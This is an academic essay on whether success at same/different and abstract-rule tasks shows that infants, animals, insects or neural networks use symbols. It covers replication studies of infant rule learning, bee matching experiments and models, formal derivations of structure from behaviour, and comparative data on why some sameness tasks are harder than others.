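Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew-Williams (2019), in *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy*, pooled 20 reports on how infants learn repetition patterns, covering 63 experiments and 1,318 infants. They found a reliable preference for new patterns, but the average effect was g = 0.25, about a quarter of the size of the original effects. It was larger, around 0.4, when the stimuli were speech or something else meaningful to infants. Results also varied between experiments. Seven-month-olds learned patterns from syllables but not from closely matched tones or animal sounds, though they did learn from tones after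 a scene that presented them as a way of communicating. In one study infants learned ABB but not AAB. Infants looked longer at new patterns in most experiments, but longer at familiar ones in some.

Rabagliati and colleagues warned that published results of this kind might overstate the effect. Samples were small, looking times are noisy, and experimenters had to make judgment calls, such as when to exclude a fussy infant. They also thought that positive findings had become easier to publish after Marcus and colleagues reported in 2007 that infants did not learn from non-speech sounds.

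In a later close replication, *Robustness of the rule-learning effect in 7-month-old infants*, Geambașu, Spit and colleagues (2023) tested 96 infants in four Dutch laboratories with the original recordings and procedure from the second experiment. The infants looked for 6.52 seconds on average when sentences had the familiar form and 6.60 seconds when they did not. They suggest one way the theory could still be right. The recordings used English sounds, such as the vowel in "die", and Dutch infants may have been too busy with the unfamiliar sounds to notice the structure.

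ManyBabies 3 largely removes that excuse. Thirty laboratories in 16 countries tested 839 infants between five and twelve months old, and Visser and colleagues analyzed data from 650 of them. They recorded new syllables from sounds common to many languages, matched them for length, pitch and loudness, and checked that adults could identify them. They committed to their analysis before collecting data. In their simulations, a study of 400 infants detected an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation more than 90% of the time.

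The laboratories found no evidence that infants distinguished familiar forms from unfamiliar ones. On the first test trial infants looked for 7.27 seconds when the form was familiar and 7.71 seconds when it was not. By the last trial the order had reversed, at 5.30 and 4.94 seconds. The data were about 30 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was one. In 30 of the 31 samples the effect did not differ significantly from zero. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of recording looks made no difference. One laboratory played the training sentences for four minutes instead of two by mistake, and its infants showed no learning either. There was also no effect among the 19 seven-month-olds who were learning English and sat in the same kind of booth as the original infants, although a group that small is weak evidence on its own.

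Wagner, Wermelinger and colleagues (2026), in *Stability in Infant Rule‐Learning?*, retested infants from one of these laboratories about six months later, when they were 11 to 18 months old. On a scale where 0.5 meant no preference, the infants averaged 0.499 on the first visit and 0.506 on the second, so the effect did not appear at the older age either.

A null result about looking times does not show that infants cannot detect sameness. Wagner and colleagues point out that pairing meaningless syllables with an unchanging checkerboard may be a poor way to test this, since an infant's looking depends on tiredness and mood as well as learning. Studies that record brain activity or pupil size might still find evidence that infants detect sameness. But the argument depends on evidence of success, and 650 infants showed none on this task. Visser and colleagues add that a rule that applies to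 any A and B should not depend on small details of the syllables, so a defender who blames those details gives up part of the rule's appeal.

This matters less for the general argument than for the claim about infants. The 14-month-olds in Hochmann and colleagues' study succeeded when tested with a different method, and adults, trained pigeons and honeybees also pass tests with new items. The success premise is secure for them, so the argument has to be judged on its other two premises.

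### Does success require variables?

Ansgar Endress, Marina Nespor and Jacques Mehler proposed in 2009 that when infants or adults generalize a pattern such as ABB to new syllables, they may be using specialized perceptual devices and not a general ability to learn rules. One device detects when a sound repeats the one just before it, much as the ear responds to a sudden rise in volume. Another is sensitive to the beginning and end of a sequence, where items are easiest to notice and remember.

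Together they could do much of what Marcus et al. attributed to rules. ABB has an adjacent repetition and ABA does not. AAB and ABB both have one, but at opposite ends, so a listener who registers the repetition and its position can tell them apart. Marcus et al. had considered a simpler version, in which an infant listens only to the last two words and hears a repetition in ABB but not in AAB. They dismissed it because infants who ignored the rest of a sequence could not have passed the earlier tests of statistical learning. That reason doesn't apply to a listener who hears the entire sentence and notices where the repetition falls.

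The two accounts differ on which patterns should be easy to learn. If people learn rules over variables, equally simple rules should be about equally easy to learn. Endress, Ghislaine Dehaene-Lambertz and Mehler tested this in 2007 with adults who heard sequences of three piano tones. The adults readily generalized patterns based on repetition, such as ABB. They did little better than chance with patterns such as "lowest, highest, middle", which are just as simple to write with variables. An earlier study by Endress and colleagues found that adults generalized a repetition at the end of a seven-syllable sequence much more easily than one in the middle.

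Several infant findings that Visser and colleagues review also suggest such a detector. Newborns responded to the difference between ABB and ABC but not to the difference between ABA and ABC, and in ABA the repeated syllables are not adjacent. Seven-month-olds learned AAB but not ABA when each A and B was itself a three-syllable sequence. Twelve-month-olds from monolingual homes who heard both patterns learned only AAB, though bilingual infants learned both. In earlier experiments by Geambașu and colleagues, Dutch infants preferred sequences with a repetition whatever they had heard in training, as if the repetition itself held their interest. These are all small studies of a kind that has replicated badly, and neither the Dutch replication nor ManyBabies 3 found a preference for repetitions. The adult results are better evidence for the detector.

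A repetition detector alone doesn't explain one finding about infants. In a 2006 study by LouAnn Gerken, nine-month-olds generalized the ABA pattern when the training sentences varied ("le di le", "wi je wi", "ji li ji"), but not when every sentence had "di" in the middle. A detector that only signals when a syllable returns would respond equally to both sets. The infants seem to have also taken account of how much the examples varied.

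Marcus et al. addressed the detector in a footnote to the original paper. They argued that to notice a repeated word, a system has to store the first word and compare the next one with it, which already looks like an algebraic rule. They have a point, because a detector that works for any syllable computes same(x, y), and two places in the system have to hold whatever x and y are. So the variable premise survives in a thin sense.

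Success does not show a general capacity to form rules. The detector's variables can only be neighboring sounds, and the only relation it detects is repetition. It cannot combine its result with other representations or learn a new pattern such as "lowest, highest, middle." Marcus et al. wanted a learning device that could extract rules of grammar relating, for example, noun phrases and verb phrases, and evidence that people notice repetitions is poor evidence that they have such a device.

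### Do variables require symbols?

The symbol premise drew the quickest response. Within months of the infant paper, several groups reported networks that they said could do the infants' task without symbols. The two sides argued about details of the simulations, but their underlying disagreement was over what would count as a network without rules.

James McClelland and David Plaut objected to the inference that new words have no overlap with familiar ones. A network generalizes when new items share something with old ones, but the overlap need not be in the raw input. Infants have heard speech for seven months and may have learned internal representations in which "ga ti ti" and "wo fe fe" already resemble each other. Marcus answered that the question had always been whether the successful networks work without rules or by implementing them, not whether some network could model the infants.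 An appeal to unspecified internal representations did not settle the question of rules.

Mark Seidenberg and Jeffrey Elman built a network, trained it to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before, and then gave it the sentences the infants had heard. The network treated new sentences differently depending on their form. Marcus objected that the training signal supplied the rule, since a teacher who says "same" or "different" after each syllable has to apply it. Seidenberg and Elman replied that what the teacher does is not part of the network. They were right, just as what a trainer does is not part of the animal. Marcus also objected that nobody tells infants whether two syllables match, and that the infants in the experiment heard only correct examples. That is a good objection to the network as a model of infants, but not to the claim that a network without built-in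 symbols can learn sameness.

Gerry Altmann and Zoltán Dienes used a network with separate connections for the old and new vocabularies, both leading to a shared core. After training it on the old words, they froze the core and let only the connections for the new words adjust as the network processed the test sentences. The network adapted more easily to sentences with the familiar form. Marcus et al. had already rejected an earlier network of this type because it needed examples of acceptable sentences in the new vocabulary, and the infants had none. The infants did get some exposure to the new words, since they heard each test sentence several times, but they heard both forms equally often and nothing marked either as correct.

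Michiro Negishi's network represented syllables by numbers on a continuous scale and generalized to new syllables. Marcus replied that a unit already works as a variable if it can take any value on a scale and passes every value on in the same way. By this standard, the small hand-set network has variables too.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network that computes hierarchical equality when each item is a 0 or a 1. The hierarchical task was supposed to be harder for anything without symbols. The network has four inputs, two hidden layers of four units and one output. The first hidden layer measures the difference within each pair, and the second compares the two differences. The output is zero if both pairs match or neither does, and above zero otherwise. The network has none of the combinatorial structure that Fodor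 and Pylyshyn required of a symbol system. A researcher can still map groups of its units onto the parts of a small logic circuit that computes same(same(a, b), same(c, d)), and could describe the network as an implementation of that circuit.

Marcus would presumably have taken this description as a concession. But if "symbol" is used in its strict sense, the network is a counterexample to the symbol premise. If the word is used loosely enough to cover the network, then passing the test is enough for honeybees and pigeons to count as having symbols.

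## The circularity objection

Geiger and colleagues treat this outcome as a reason to stop inferring from success that a system uses symbols. Their objection takes up a single paragraph near the start of their paper and combines several complaints that need separate answers.

The objection is that the reasoning behind the symbolic explanation is circular. A researcher sees an infant respond to sameness, infers that the infant has a symbol for "same", and then cites the symbol to explain the response, even though the response is the only evidence for the symbol.

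Another complaint is that the inference has no natural stopping point. Once we use it to attribute the symbol to newborns and honeybees, Geiger and colleagues write, "we presuppose symbolic representations universally".

They also object that the inference cannot explain difficulty, for instance why some animals learn in dozens of trials and others need tens of thousands.

Finally, Geiger and colleagues extend the charge to computer models that contain a ready-made function returning "true" for identical items. Michael Frank, one of Geiger's coauthors, had built such models with Joshua Tenenbaum in 2011. Geiger and colleagues agree that these models are useful for studying how broadly people generalize, but a model that starts with equality cannot show how anyone acquires it. Similarly, they argue that it doesn't help to say the word "same" gets its meaning from a mental primitive SAME, because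 someone still has to specify the primitive's inputs and outputs and how it combines with other symbols.

### Newborns and honeybees

The newborn evidence that Geiger and colleagues cite is a 2012 study by Judit Gervain, Iris Berent and Janet Werker. They used optical imaging, which shines near-infrared light through the skull and uses the light that returns to estimate how much oxygen the blood in each region carries. In three experiments, newborns' brains responded more strongly to syllable sequences that contained a repetition, and responded differently to repetitions at the start and end of a sequence.

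The earlier study *The neonate brain detects speech structure* (Gervain and others, 2008) used the same method with 22 newborns, who heard ABB sequences such as "mubaba" and "penana" mixed with ABC sequences such as "mubage" and "penaku". The ABB sequences produced a larger response in the temporal and left frontal areas. Because the syllables kept changing, the response could not depend on any particular syllable. Nallet (2023), in *The neonate brain's sensitivity to repetition-based structure*, found that newborns also respond differently to musical tones with and without repetitions, although the response takes a different form than it does for speech.

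These findings are weak evidence that newborns have a symbol. The babies had no task to perform, so the studies show that something in the brain registers repetition, but not that newborns can use the difference for anything. A repetition detector of the kind Endress and colleagues proposed would be enough to explain the results, especially since the newborns in the 2008 study did not distinguish ABA from ABC.

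The honeybee study is a better test case, because the bees had to choose. In 2001, a team led by Giurfa trained individually marked bees to fly into a Y-shaped maze for sugar water. Each bee passed a sample at the entrance, then chose between two arms, one marked with the same stimulus and the other with a different one. One group trained with blue and yellow discs and another with vertical and horizontal black-and-white gratings. The sample carried no reward. The sugar switched between the arms at random, so a bee could not succeed by always choosing the same side.

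After 60 training trials, the bees trained on colors were tested on gratings, and vice versa. They chose the matching arm about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did about as well as with their training stimuli. They received no reward with the new stimuli, so they could not have learned the answers during the test. Other bees transferred matching from odors to colors, and still others learned to choose the arm that differed from the sample.

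Giurfa answers one deflationary explanation. Foraging bees tend to stay with one kind of flower, and critics suggested that a bee in the maze simply prefers whatever it has just seen. But bees stay with a flower because it has fed them, and the sample in the maze never did. The habit would also lead bees to the wrong arm when the reward is in the non-matching one. In a later study, bees matched displays by the number of items, although the items differed in color, shape and arrangement. They succeeded with two or three items and became unreliable at four.

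Giurfa concludes that bees have an abstract representation of sameness, and that it is fair to speak of concepts, "irrespective of the nature of their conceptual knowledge". The claim is careful, but it is also a good example of what Geiger and colleagues object to. Giurfa infers that bees have the concept, whatever having it amounts to, because they pass the tests that researchers use for vertebrates.

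### A circuit that passes the bees' test

Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues (2018), in *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network inspired by the insect brain*, show that bees may need only a simple network to learn abstract concepts. They simulated the mushroom bodies, a pair of structures in the bee's brain that combine information from different senses and where much of its learning happens. In the full version, 144 input neurons connect at random to 5,000 Kenyon cells, the main cells of the mushroom bodies. The Kenyon cells connect to eight output neurons, some of which push the bee to enter the arm it is facing while others hold it back. Six more neurons add up the activity of the Kenyon cells and can inhibit the output neurons.

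The circuit's memory of the sample is a weaker response when the sample is repeated. In real bees, Kenyon cells respond up to 50% less to a repeated stimulus, even without reward or punishment. The model reduces their output to 70% for a repeated stimulus. If a new stimulus produces 100 units of total activity, the same stimulus produces only 70 when the bee has just seen it at the entrance. The summing neurons have a threshold between these two values, so they fire for a new stimulus and stay silent for the sample. This works for any stimulus because the summing neurons respond only to the total.

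The circuit must still learn what to do when the summing neurons fire. It learns to match by learning to avoid new stimuli. Suppose the matching arm holds the sugar and the bee enters the other one. The summing neurons are active and no reward comes, so their inhibition of the "enter" neurons grows by 0.02, which makes the bee less likely to enter an arm with a new stimulus next time. If the non-matching arm holds the sugar, entering it brings a reward and the inhibition shrinks by 0.01. These connections don't change when the bee enters the matching arm, because the summing neurons are then silent.

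Cope and colleagues ran 360 simulated bees, each with its own random wiring. The simulated bees' learning curves followed those of the real bees, and they transferred the rule to new stimuli. Switching off learning at the summing neurons eliminated this transfer, while learning between the Kenyon cells and the output neurons did not affect it.

This circuit avoids the problem Marcus found in ordinary networks, where new stimuli meet untrained weights. The connections into its summing neurons are fixed in advance, and the connections out of them, which do change, are shared by all stimuli. A believer in symbols could therefore say that the circuit has a comparison built in, and this is partly right. But the comparison is a side effect of cells tiring, which happens in many species and brain areas and which nobody would call a symbol for "same". The circuit is symbolic in the causal sense,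 since one internal state controls the choice whatever the stimuli are. Even so, the state that goes with "same" is silence, and the circuit has nothing that could take part in a further comparison.

The model shows that a solver could pass the bees' test in this way, but not that bees do. Cope and colleagues chose the threshold so that the summing neurons would respond only to new stimuli, and the role they give these neurons is a hypothesis. The timing also fits poorly, since the drop in the Kenyon cells' response lasts several minutes but, according to Giurfa's review, bees remember the sample for only about five seconds. The drop also would not obviously help a bee match three circles to three stars, unless some of the cells respond to number itself.

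### Circular or too permissive?

In a play by Molière, a candidate for a medical degree explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, which is just a power to make people sleep. The audience laughs because the answer repeats the question. The answer does imply that the cause is in the opium and not in the patient's expectations, and this turned out to be true. But it is a bad explanation because nothing else follows from it. Once chemists had isolated morphine, they could weigh it, give it without the rest of the opium, and look for drugs that block its effect.

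Inferring a cause from an effect and then using the cause to explain the effect is also generally legitimate. Astronomers infer from the reddening of a galaxy's light that the galaxy is moving away, and they explain the reddening by the motion. The philosopher Carl Hempel called such explanations self-evidencing. They are respectable as long as the cause has other consequences that investigators can check, and the investigators have considered what else might produce the effect.

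So the inference from success to symbols is better described as too permissive than as circular. It isn't strictly circular, because success is some evidence for the hypothesis, but that evidence may be very weak. Suppose we start with an even chance that an animal has a symbol for "same", and that animals with the symbol always pass a matching test. If animals without it pass nine times out of ten, a pass raises the chance only to about 53%. If they pass one time in twenty, a pass raises it to about 95%. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how often solvers without symbols pass, and the insect circuit suggests that they may often pass simple matching tests.

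The symbolic explanation does become circular if the researcher lets no result count against it. Someone who says that the bee must have a symbol because it passed, and that the ape must lack one because it failed, is only relabeling the results.

Independent evidence would prevent this circularity. If a solver has a symbol for "same", we should be able to find signs of it apart from the success it is meant to explain. The solver might use the same state in several tasks, so that damaging the state impairs all of them. An animal that has learned to label pairs as "same" in one task might apply the label in another without new training. Neural recordings could also help. Cope and colleagues mention that the activity of some prefrontal neurons in rhesus monkeys correlates with success in recognizing sameness, although this does not distinguish a symbol from any other state that the answer depends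 on. The chimpanzee studies are better in one respect, because researchers knew which chimpanzees had learned tokens for "same" and "different" before testing them on pairs of pairs, so the explanation did not depend on the test result.

The complaint about built-in predicates is harder to judge, because every model has to assume something. Geiger and colleagues' networks start with a distinct and reliable code for each item, which amounts to assuming that the solver can already tell one item from another. A model that starts with equality can't explain how a learner acquires it. But a built-in predicate can be a reasonable starting point for explaining why people find one pattern easier than another, because the explanation might lie in other parts of the model, such as a limit on memory.

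### Accepting symbols in insects

One reply is to accept that insects have symbols, the conclusion that Geiger and colleagues find embarrassing. The psychologist C. R. Gallistel has argued for decades that they do, mainly from the way they navigate. A desert ant wanders in search of food, sometimes for hundreds of meters, and then runs more or less straight back to a nest it cannot see. To do this, it has to combine the distance and direction of every leg into a running total. Gallistel concludes that the ant must store numbers in a memory that its brain can read and update. He defines a symbol as a physical thing that carries information forward in time in a form that later computations can use. This definition requires less than Fodor and Pylyshyn's, so an ant can have symbols without having anything like sentences in its head.

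If Gallistel is right, a theory that attributes symbols to bees isn't too permissive, just as a theory of inheritance isn't too permissive because it attributes genes to them. But if all solvers have symbols, symbols can't explain why the solvers differ. Anyone who takes this view has to explain difficulty by something else, such as memory, attention, or what the symbols can connect with.

Performance differs even within one species. Chow et al. (2022) trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a goal of the same color. Bees trained with yellow and orange-red needed more practice than bees trained with blue and yellow, and the blue-and-yellow group then did very well with a color they had not trained on. Both groups learned the same rule, so a symbol for "same" doesn't explain why the colors made a difference.

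Researchers also disagree about whether ants support Gallistel's general claim. Farquharson (2018), in a thesis about the argument, replies that Gallistel misrepresents neural network models by treating them as if they were meant to compute with symbols. *No Need for a Cognitive Map* (Cruse and Wehner, 2011) presents a neural network that tracks its position, remembers landmarks, and performs several feats of navigation that researchers have taken as signs of an inner map. The network contains information about absolute position, but only the part that steers by this information can use it. This may still be a symbol in Gallistel's sense, since the network carries a value forward and adds to it. But it falls well short of the language of thought, in which representations are available for inference in general.

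### Asking for a harder task

The opposite reply, which Premack gave, is to agree that simple matching proves nothing and to reserve the inference for tasks that a simpler mechanism cannot do. *Sameness Versus Difference From Physical Similarity to Analogy* suggests that matching relations between relations of relations is probably beyond any nonhuman, and perhaps beyond children.

Making a task harder each time an unwelcome animal passes it looks like cheating, unless there is a reason, stated beforehand, why solvers without symbols should fail the harder task. For hierarchical equality, Premack's reason was that AA and BB do not look alike. The insect circuit illustrates this. Suppose the circuit looks at icons one at a time, and a new icon produces 1 unit of activity and a repeated one 0.7. After the sample pair AA, it has to choose BB over CD. The pair BB gives 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 units and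 CD gives 2. After the sample EF, it has to choose CD, but the totals are still 1.7 and 2, because the sample has tired only the cells for E and F. The circuit can learn to prefer BB or to prefer CD, and either way it will be right half the time. To do better, it would need to remember the result of its first comparison until it makes the second.

So the harder task distinguishes mechanisms that simple matching does not. It also partly explains difficulty, since tasks that need a stored result should be harder than tasks that don't. Kroupin and Carey give an account of this kind, in which only the relational task requires a symbol.

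But this one circuit's failure does not show that every solver without symbols would fail. The small hand-built network for items of 0 and 1 computes hierarchical equality without a system of symbols. A yes-or-no requirement also predicts only two levels of difficulty, but the bumblebees' results vary within the easier level.

### Deriving structure from behavior

A more ambitious reply is to replace the loose inference with a proof. *Formalising the role of behaviour in neuroscience* (Piantadosi and Gallistel, 2024) aims to show that certain patterns of behavior logically imply certain structures in the brain. One example is an ant that can tell how far it is from its nest. The paper proves that, under a few simple conditions, the ant must contain something isomorphic to the natural numbers, meaning that its internal states match the numbers one for one and change as the numbers do.

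In a simplified case, an ant walks away from its nest in a straight line over featureless ground, and whenever it turns back, it stops after exactly as many steps as it took on the way out. We assume that the ant's next action depends only on its internal state and what it currently senses, and that each outward step changes that state in a way that depends only on the previous state.

1. Call the ant's state after n outward steps sₙ.
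2. If s₃ and s₅ were the same state, the ant would walk equally far home from both places. It actually walks three steps from one and five from the other, so the states differ. The same holds for any two distances.
3. Each outward step turns sₙ into sₙ₊₁, so a step does to the states what adding 1 does to the numbers.
4. The states therefore correspond to 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the correspondence preserves "add 1". That is the isomorphism.

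The proof needs two qualifications. A real ant has a limited range, so it can have only a large finite stretch of the numbers. Several brain states might also correspond to a single distance, as long as they never lead to different behavior. We can group those states and apply the proof to the groups. Piantadosi and Gallistel look for the simplest description that still predicts behavior as fully as possible, and this grouping removes distinctions that don't help predict it.

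They treat movement in two dimensions similarly. An ant that walks 3 meters east and then 4 meters north should search for its nest in the same place as one that walks 4 meters north and then 3 meters east. Each further leg shifts the correct place by that leg's length and direction. So the ant's states must combine the way pairs of coordinates add, and both of these walks give (3, 4).

This improves on inferring symbols from success alone, because the conclusion follows from stated conditions and specifies exactly how much structure the behavior requires. For equality, the answer depends on how the experimenter presents the items.

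If a solver sees both items at once and answers "same" or "different", grouping the states that lead to the same behavior gives two groups. With 100 pictures there are 10,000 ordered pairs, and one group covers the 100 "same" pairs while the other covers the 9,900 "different" pairs. Because the task ends with the answer, nothing follows about how the two groups relate. The proof yields only a two-way partition of pairs, which is no more structure than a two-position switch has.

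Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* shows how little this amounts to. Some crickets have ears that detect the ultrasound of hunting bats. Suppose a cell in such an ear is either on or off. We can easily find a relation between the two states that mirrors a relation between ultrasound and ordinary noise. For instance, the cell fires 50 times faster when on, and ultrasound has a much higher frequency than the noise. So even a simple detector can share structure with the world. Artiga argues that a stricter notion of representation would require the animal to use the relation between the states, as a traveler uses the distance between two dots on a map. The cricket uses each state separately, and so does a solver that pushes one button for "same" and another for "different".

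When there is a delay between the items, the behavior does imply something like a variable, a place in the system that can hold any item. Suppose the solver sees one picture, then another, and answers. Its state after seeing picture x must differ from its state after seeing picture z, because if x comes next, the answer is "same" in the first case and "different" in the second. The solver therefore needs 100 distinguishable memory states for 100 pictures. The insect circuit meets this requirement with its pattern of tired cells. The bees are right only about 75% of the time, so the argument has to use odds instead of certain answers, but it still holds because states that lead to different odds of choosing an arm are different states.

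Hierarchical equality with a delay involves something closer to a symbol. The solver sees one pair, then a second, and judges whether the relation is the same in both. After the first pair, only whether it was "same" or "different" affects the right answer, so the solver's possible states fall into two groups. The answer is "yes" if both pairs are "same" or both are "different", and "no" otherwise. A solver that can do this with any new items has an internal distinction that represents the relation after the items have gone and is used in a further step according to a rule, which meets most of the loose definition of a symbol.

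It still isn't a symbol in the strict sense. The solver might have different brain states for AA and EE that happen to have the same effects, in which case there is no single token for "same". It might be able to use the result only for this one comparison. The argument also depends on the delay. Most relational matching tests keep the sample in view while the animal chooses, so the animal doesn't have to finish the first comparison before looking at the choices, and its behavior implies much less.

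The proof also applies whatever the solver is made of, so a trained neural network that passes the delayed tests must have the derived structure, just as a bee or a baboon must. Piantadosi and Gallistel treat the question of which brain structures have the required form and are physically plausible, given factors such as how much energy they use and how densely they store information, as a separate one.

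Geiger and colleagues concede that a symbolic rule produced their training labels. They also allow that a network without explicit operators may contain elements that play the same causal role as symbols, so a defender of symbols could say that such networks have learned them. They think the disagreement would then be mostly about words. These concessions weaken their use of "non-symbolic" to describe what their networks do, but they don't affect their complaint about difficulty. A bumblebee trained on yellow and orange-red and one trained on blue and yellow both learn to sort matching colors from non-matching ones. The structure derived from their behavior is the same, so it doesn't explain why one of them needed more practice.

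## Why some same-different tasks are harder than others

The difference in how much practice the bumblebees needed is small compared with other differences in same-different learning. Newly hatched ducklings pick up a same-different relation in under half an hour, pigeons need thousands of trials, and most baboons that try the relational version never learn it. Researchers can use these differences to test the rival theories, because each theory implies a different ranking of tasks by difficulty.

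### What solvers find easy and hard

Anthony Wright, Jeffrey Katz and their colleagues gave several species the same two-picture task and varied how many pictures each animal trained with. Wright and Kelly (2017) summarize the results in *Comparative approaches to same/different abstract-concept learning*. Training started with eight pictures, which make 64 ordered pairs. Each time an animal mastered its training set, the experimenters tested it on new pictures and then doubled the set. Pigeons and monkeys took 3,000 to 4,000 trials to learn the first set and then scored 50% on new pictures, no better than guessing. Their scores on new pictures rose as the set grew. Monkeys became as accurate on new pictures as on old ones, at 80% to 85%, when the set reached 128 pictures, while pigeons needed 256.

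Clark's nutcrackers, crow relatives that hide thousands of pine seeds and find them months later, scored 66% on new pictures after training with only eight, and reached full transfer at 128. *Concept learning set-size functions for Clark's nutcrackers* (2016) reports that each doubling of the training set raised their accuracy on new pictures by about the same number of percentage points. Wright and Kelly had expected the seed-hiding to help, but magpies, which rely much less on hidden food, did just as well.

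The size of the starting set matters too. In *Concept Learning Carryover Effects From the Initial Training Set in Pigeons*, Nakamura, Wright and colleagues started three groups of pigeons on 32, 64 or 1,024 pictures. The birds that started with 32 learned as fast as earlier birds that had started with eight, and they transferred better than those birds did once their set had grown to 32. Perhaps pigeons that start with few pictures get into the habit of memorizing pairs, which is feasible with the 64 pairs that eight pictures make but not with the 65,536 that 256 pictures make.

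The novelty of the test pictures may account for some of the effect. According to *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, pigeons tend to be wary of new things, and their matching accuracy drops when unfamiliar items appear. A bird that has trained with hundreds of pictures has had more chance to get used to new ones.

Ducklings are much faster than pigeons. In a 2016 experiment by Antone Martinho and Alex Kacelnik, which Wright and Kelly describe, newly hatched ducklings spent 25 minutes with a pair of moving objects, either identical or different. Ducklings this young imprint, or learn to follow whatever moves near them. After half an hour in the dark, they preferred to follow a new pair that showed the familiar relation. They didn't have to report the relation or use it for anything else, so their speed doesn't show that they would beat pigeons at the pigeons' task.

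Relational matching, where AA goes with BB and AB with CD, is much harder. In *Generalized Relational Matching by Guinea Baboons* (2011), Joël Fagot and Roger Thompson gave the task to 29 baboons, which could work at it whenever they liked. Six learned it, and five of these transferred it to new shapes. Five also learned a version in which the wrong answer shared a shape with the sample, as described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Monkeys Might Be More Logical Than We Think*. After a sample of two triangles, for example, the baboon had to choose two squares over a triangle and a circle. One successful baboon needed 179 sets of 100 trials to learn the tasks, but only 39 sets to relearn them a year later. Another needed 154 sets, then 17.

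In 2015 Anna Smirnova, Zoya Zorina, Tanya Obozova and Edward Wasserman reported that two hooded crows passed relational matching, which requires matching one pair to another, without any training in it. The crows already had plenty of practice matching single displays by color, shape and number.

Children usually start passing between four and six. Hochmann and colleagues showed preschoolers a sample card with two icons and asked which of two other cards went with it. Each child had eight trials with feedback and then eight test trials without it. On the test trials, five-year-olds were right 71% of the time and four-year-olds 54%, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Other groups of four-year-olds do better, including those Shivaram and colleagues tested in 2026, so the age of success depends on the procedure.

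| Solvers | Task | Practice | Result with new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ducklings | Following a moving pair | 25 minutes with one pair | Preferred pairs with the familiar relation |
| Nutcrackers | Two pictures, same or different | Growing sets of pictures | 66% after 8 pictures, full transfer after 128 |
| Monkeys | Two pictures, same or different | Growing sets of pictures | 50% after 8 pictures, full transfer after 128 |
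| Pigeons | Two pictures, same or different | Growing sets of pictures | 50% after 8 pictures, full transfer after 256 |
| Hooded crows | Relational matching | Simple matching only | Both crows passed |
| Baboons | Relational matching | Thousands of trials | 6 of 29 learned, and 5 of them transferred |
| Four-year-olds | Relational matching | 8 trials | 54% |
| Five-year-olds | Relational matching | 8 trials | 71% |

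### Entropy

Some solvers who fail with pairs succeed when each display contains 16 icons. An obvious explanation is that a larger display makes the relation easier to see. Another is that these solvers respond to entropy, the measure of a display's variety mentioned earlier. If p is the share of the display that one kind of icon takes up, then

H = the sum of p × log₂(1/p) over all the kinds of icon in the display

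A few cases show how the measure behaves:

- Any number of identical icons: there is one kind, with p = 1, so H = 1 × log₂(1) = 0.
- Sixteen different icons: there are sixteen kinds, each with p = 1/16, so H = 16 × 1/16 × log₂(16) = 4.
- Two different icons: there are two kinds, each with p = 1/2, so H = 2 × 1/2 × log₂(2) = 1.
- Thirteen copies of one icon and three odd ones: H = 13/16 × log₂(16/13) + 3 × 1/16 × log₂(16), which is about 0.24 + 0.75, or 1.

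An animal that notices only large differences in variety will pass with 16 icons, where it must tell 0 bits of entropy from 4, but fail with pairs, where it must tell 0 from 1.

Edward Wasserman, Michael Young and Joël Fagot tested this with pigeons and baboons, in experiments reviewed by Hochmann and colleagues. Animals that had learned to tell 16 identical icons from 16 different ones could also do it with eight icons, where entropy is 0 for the identical icons and 3 for the different ones, but not with two. The rule "all the same" applies to displays of any size, so an animal using it should have succeeded with two icons as well. The pigeons responded "same" to a pair of different icons about as often as to a pair of identical ones. Both species also had trouble telling 16 identical icons from 13 identical icons and three odd ones.

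With mixed arrays, the animals' "different" responses rose gradually with entropy. The animals responded alike to arrays with nearly the same entropy, even when the mix of icons differed. For example, eight pairs of icons have an entropy of 3, and an array with five copies of one icon, three of another and eight single icons has an entropy of almost 3. By contrast, about 80% of human adults with the same training call every array "different" unless all its icons match.

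Entropy can even produce success at relational matching. Fagot, Wasserman and Young (2001), in *Discriminating the relation between relations*, trained two baboons to choose between two 16-picture arrays, one of identical pictures and one of all different pictures, according to which type the sample was. The sample never shared a picture with the choices, and the baboons also succeeded with new pictures. Tests with mixed arrays suggested that they were matching by entropy.

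In 2008, Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli drew on such results to argue that an animal can succeed on these tasks without a concept of sameness. On their account, it can estimate how varied each display is and choose the one whose variety is closest to the sample's. AA goes with BB because both have an entropy of 0, and AB goes with CD because both have an entropy of 1. The relational task is then ordinary matching along a single dimension, like matching by brightness. If they are right, Premack's test does not show whether an animal can compare relations.

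For pairs, though, the difference between detecting entropy and detecting sameness is partly a matter of wording. The entropy of a pair is 0 if the items match and 1 if they don't, so it equals 1 − same(x, y), and an animal that reliably detects it has computed equality. The empirical question is what kind of internal state the animal uses. It could be an estimate of variety, which changes with the size of the display and blurs small differences, or a category that stays the same for displays of two icons and sixteen.

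The evidence is mixed, even for baboons. In *Baboons, like humans, solve analogy by categorical abstraction of relations*, Flemming, Thompson and Fagot (2013) gave baboons and people a relational task that either strategy could solve, and concluded that both species judged by category. Pigeons that train on pairs from the start also reach 80% to 85% on new pairs, so they can learn to tell an entropy of 0 from an entropy of 1. In *Same/Different Concept Learning* (2006), pigeons still transferred fully when they saw the two pictures separately, with delays of up to 30 seconds between them, so they were not relying on how a matching pair looks side by side.

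Entropy also can't explain why pigeons need to train with so many pictures before they transfer to new ones. Two different pictures have an entropy of 1 whether they come from a set of eight or a set of 256, yet pigeons transfer only after training with the larger set.

### Two ways for a child to succeed

To find out which strategy children use, Hochmann and colleagues tested groups of 24 children on relational matching with three kinds of stimuli: pairs, 16-icon arrays that were either uniform or all different, and 16-icon arrays that were either uniform or had three odd icons. The third kind has as many icons as the second but only as much entropy contrast as pairs.

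| Age | Pairs (entropy 0 or 1) | 16 icons (entropy 0 or 4) | 16 icons (entropy 0 or 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 54% | 66% | 52% |
| Four | 54% | 86% | 65% |
| Five | 71% | 97% | Not tested |

The 97% comes from trials with feedback, and the three-year-olds took the pairs test after practicing with 16-icon arrays. They performed above chance only when the difference in entropy was large. When they had to sort mixed arrays, their choices shifted gradually with entropy, as the animals' did.

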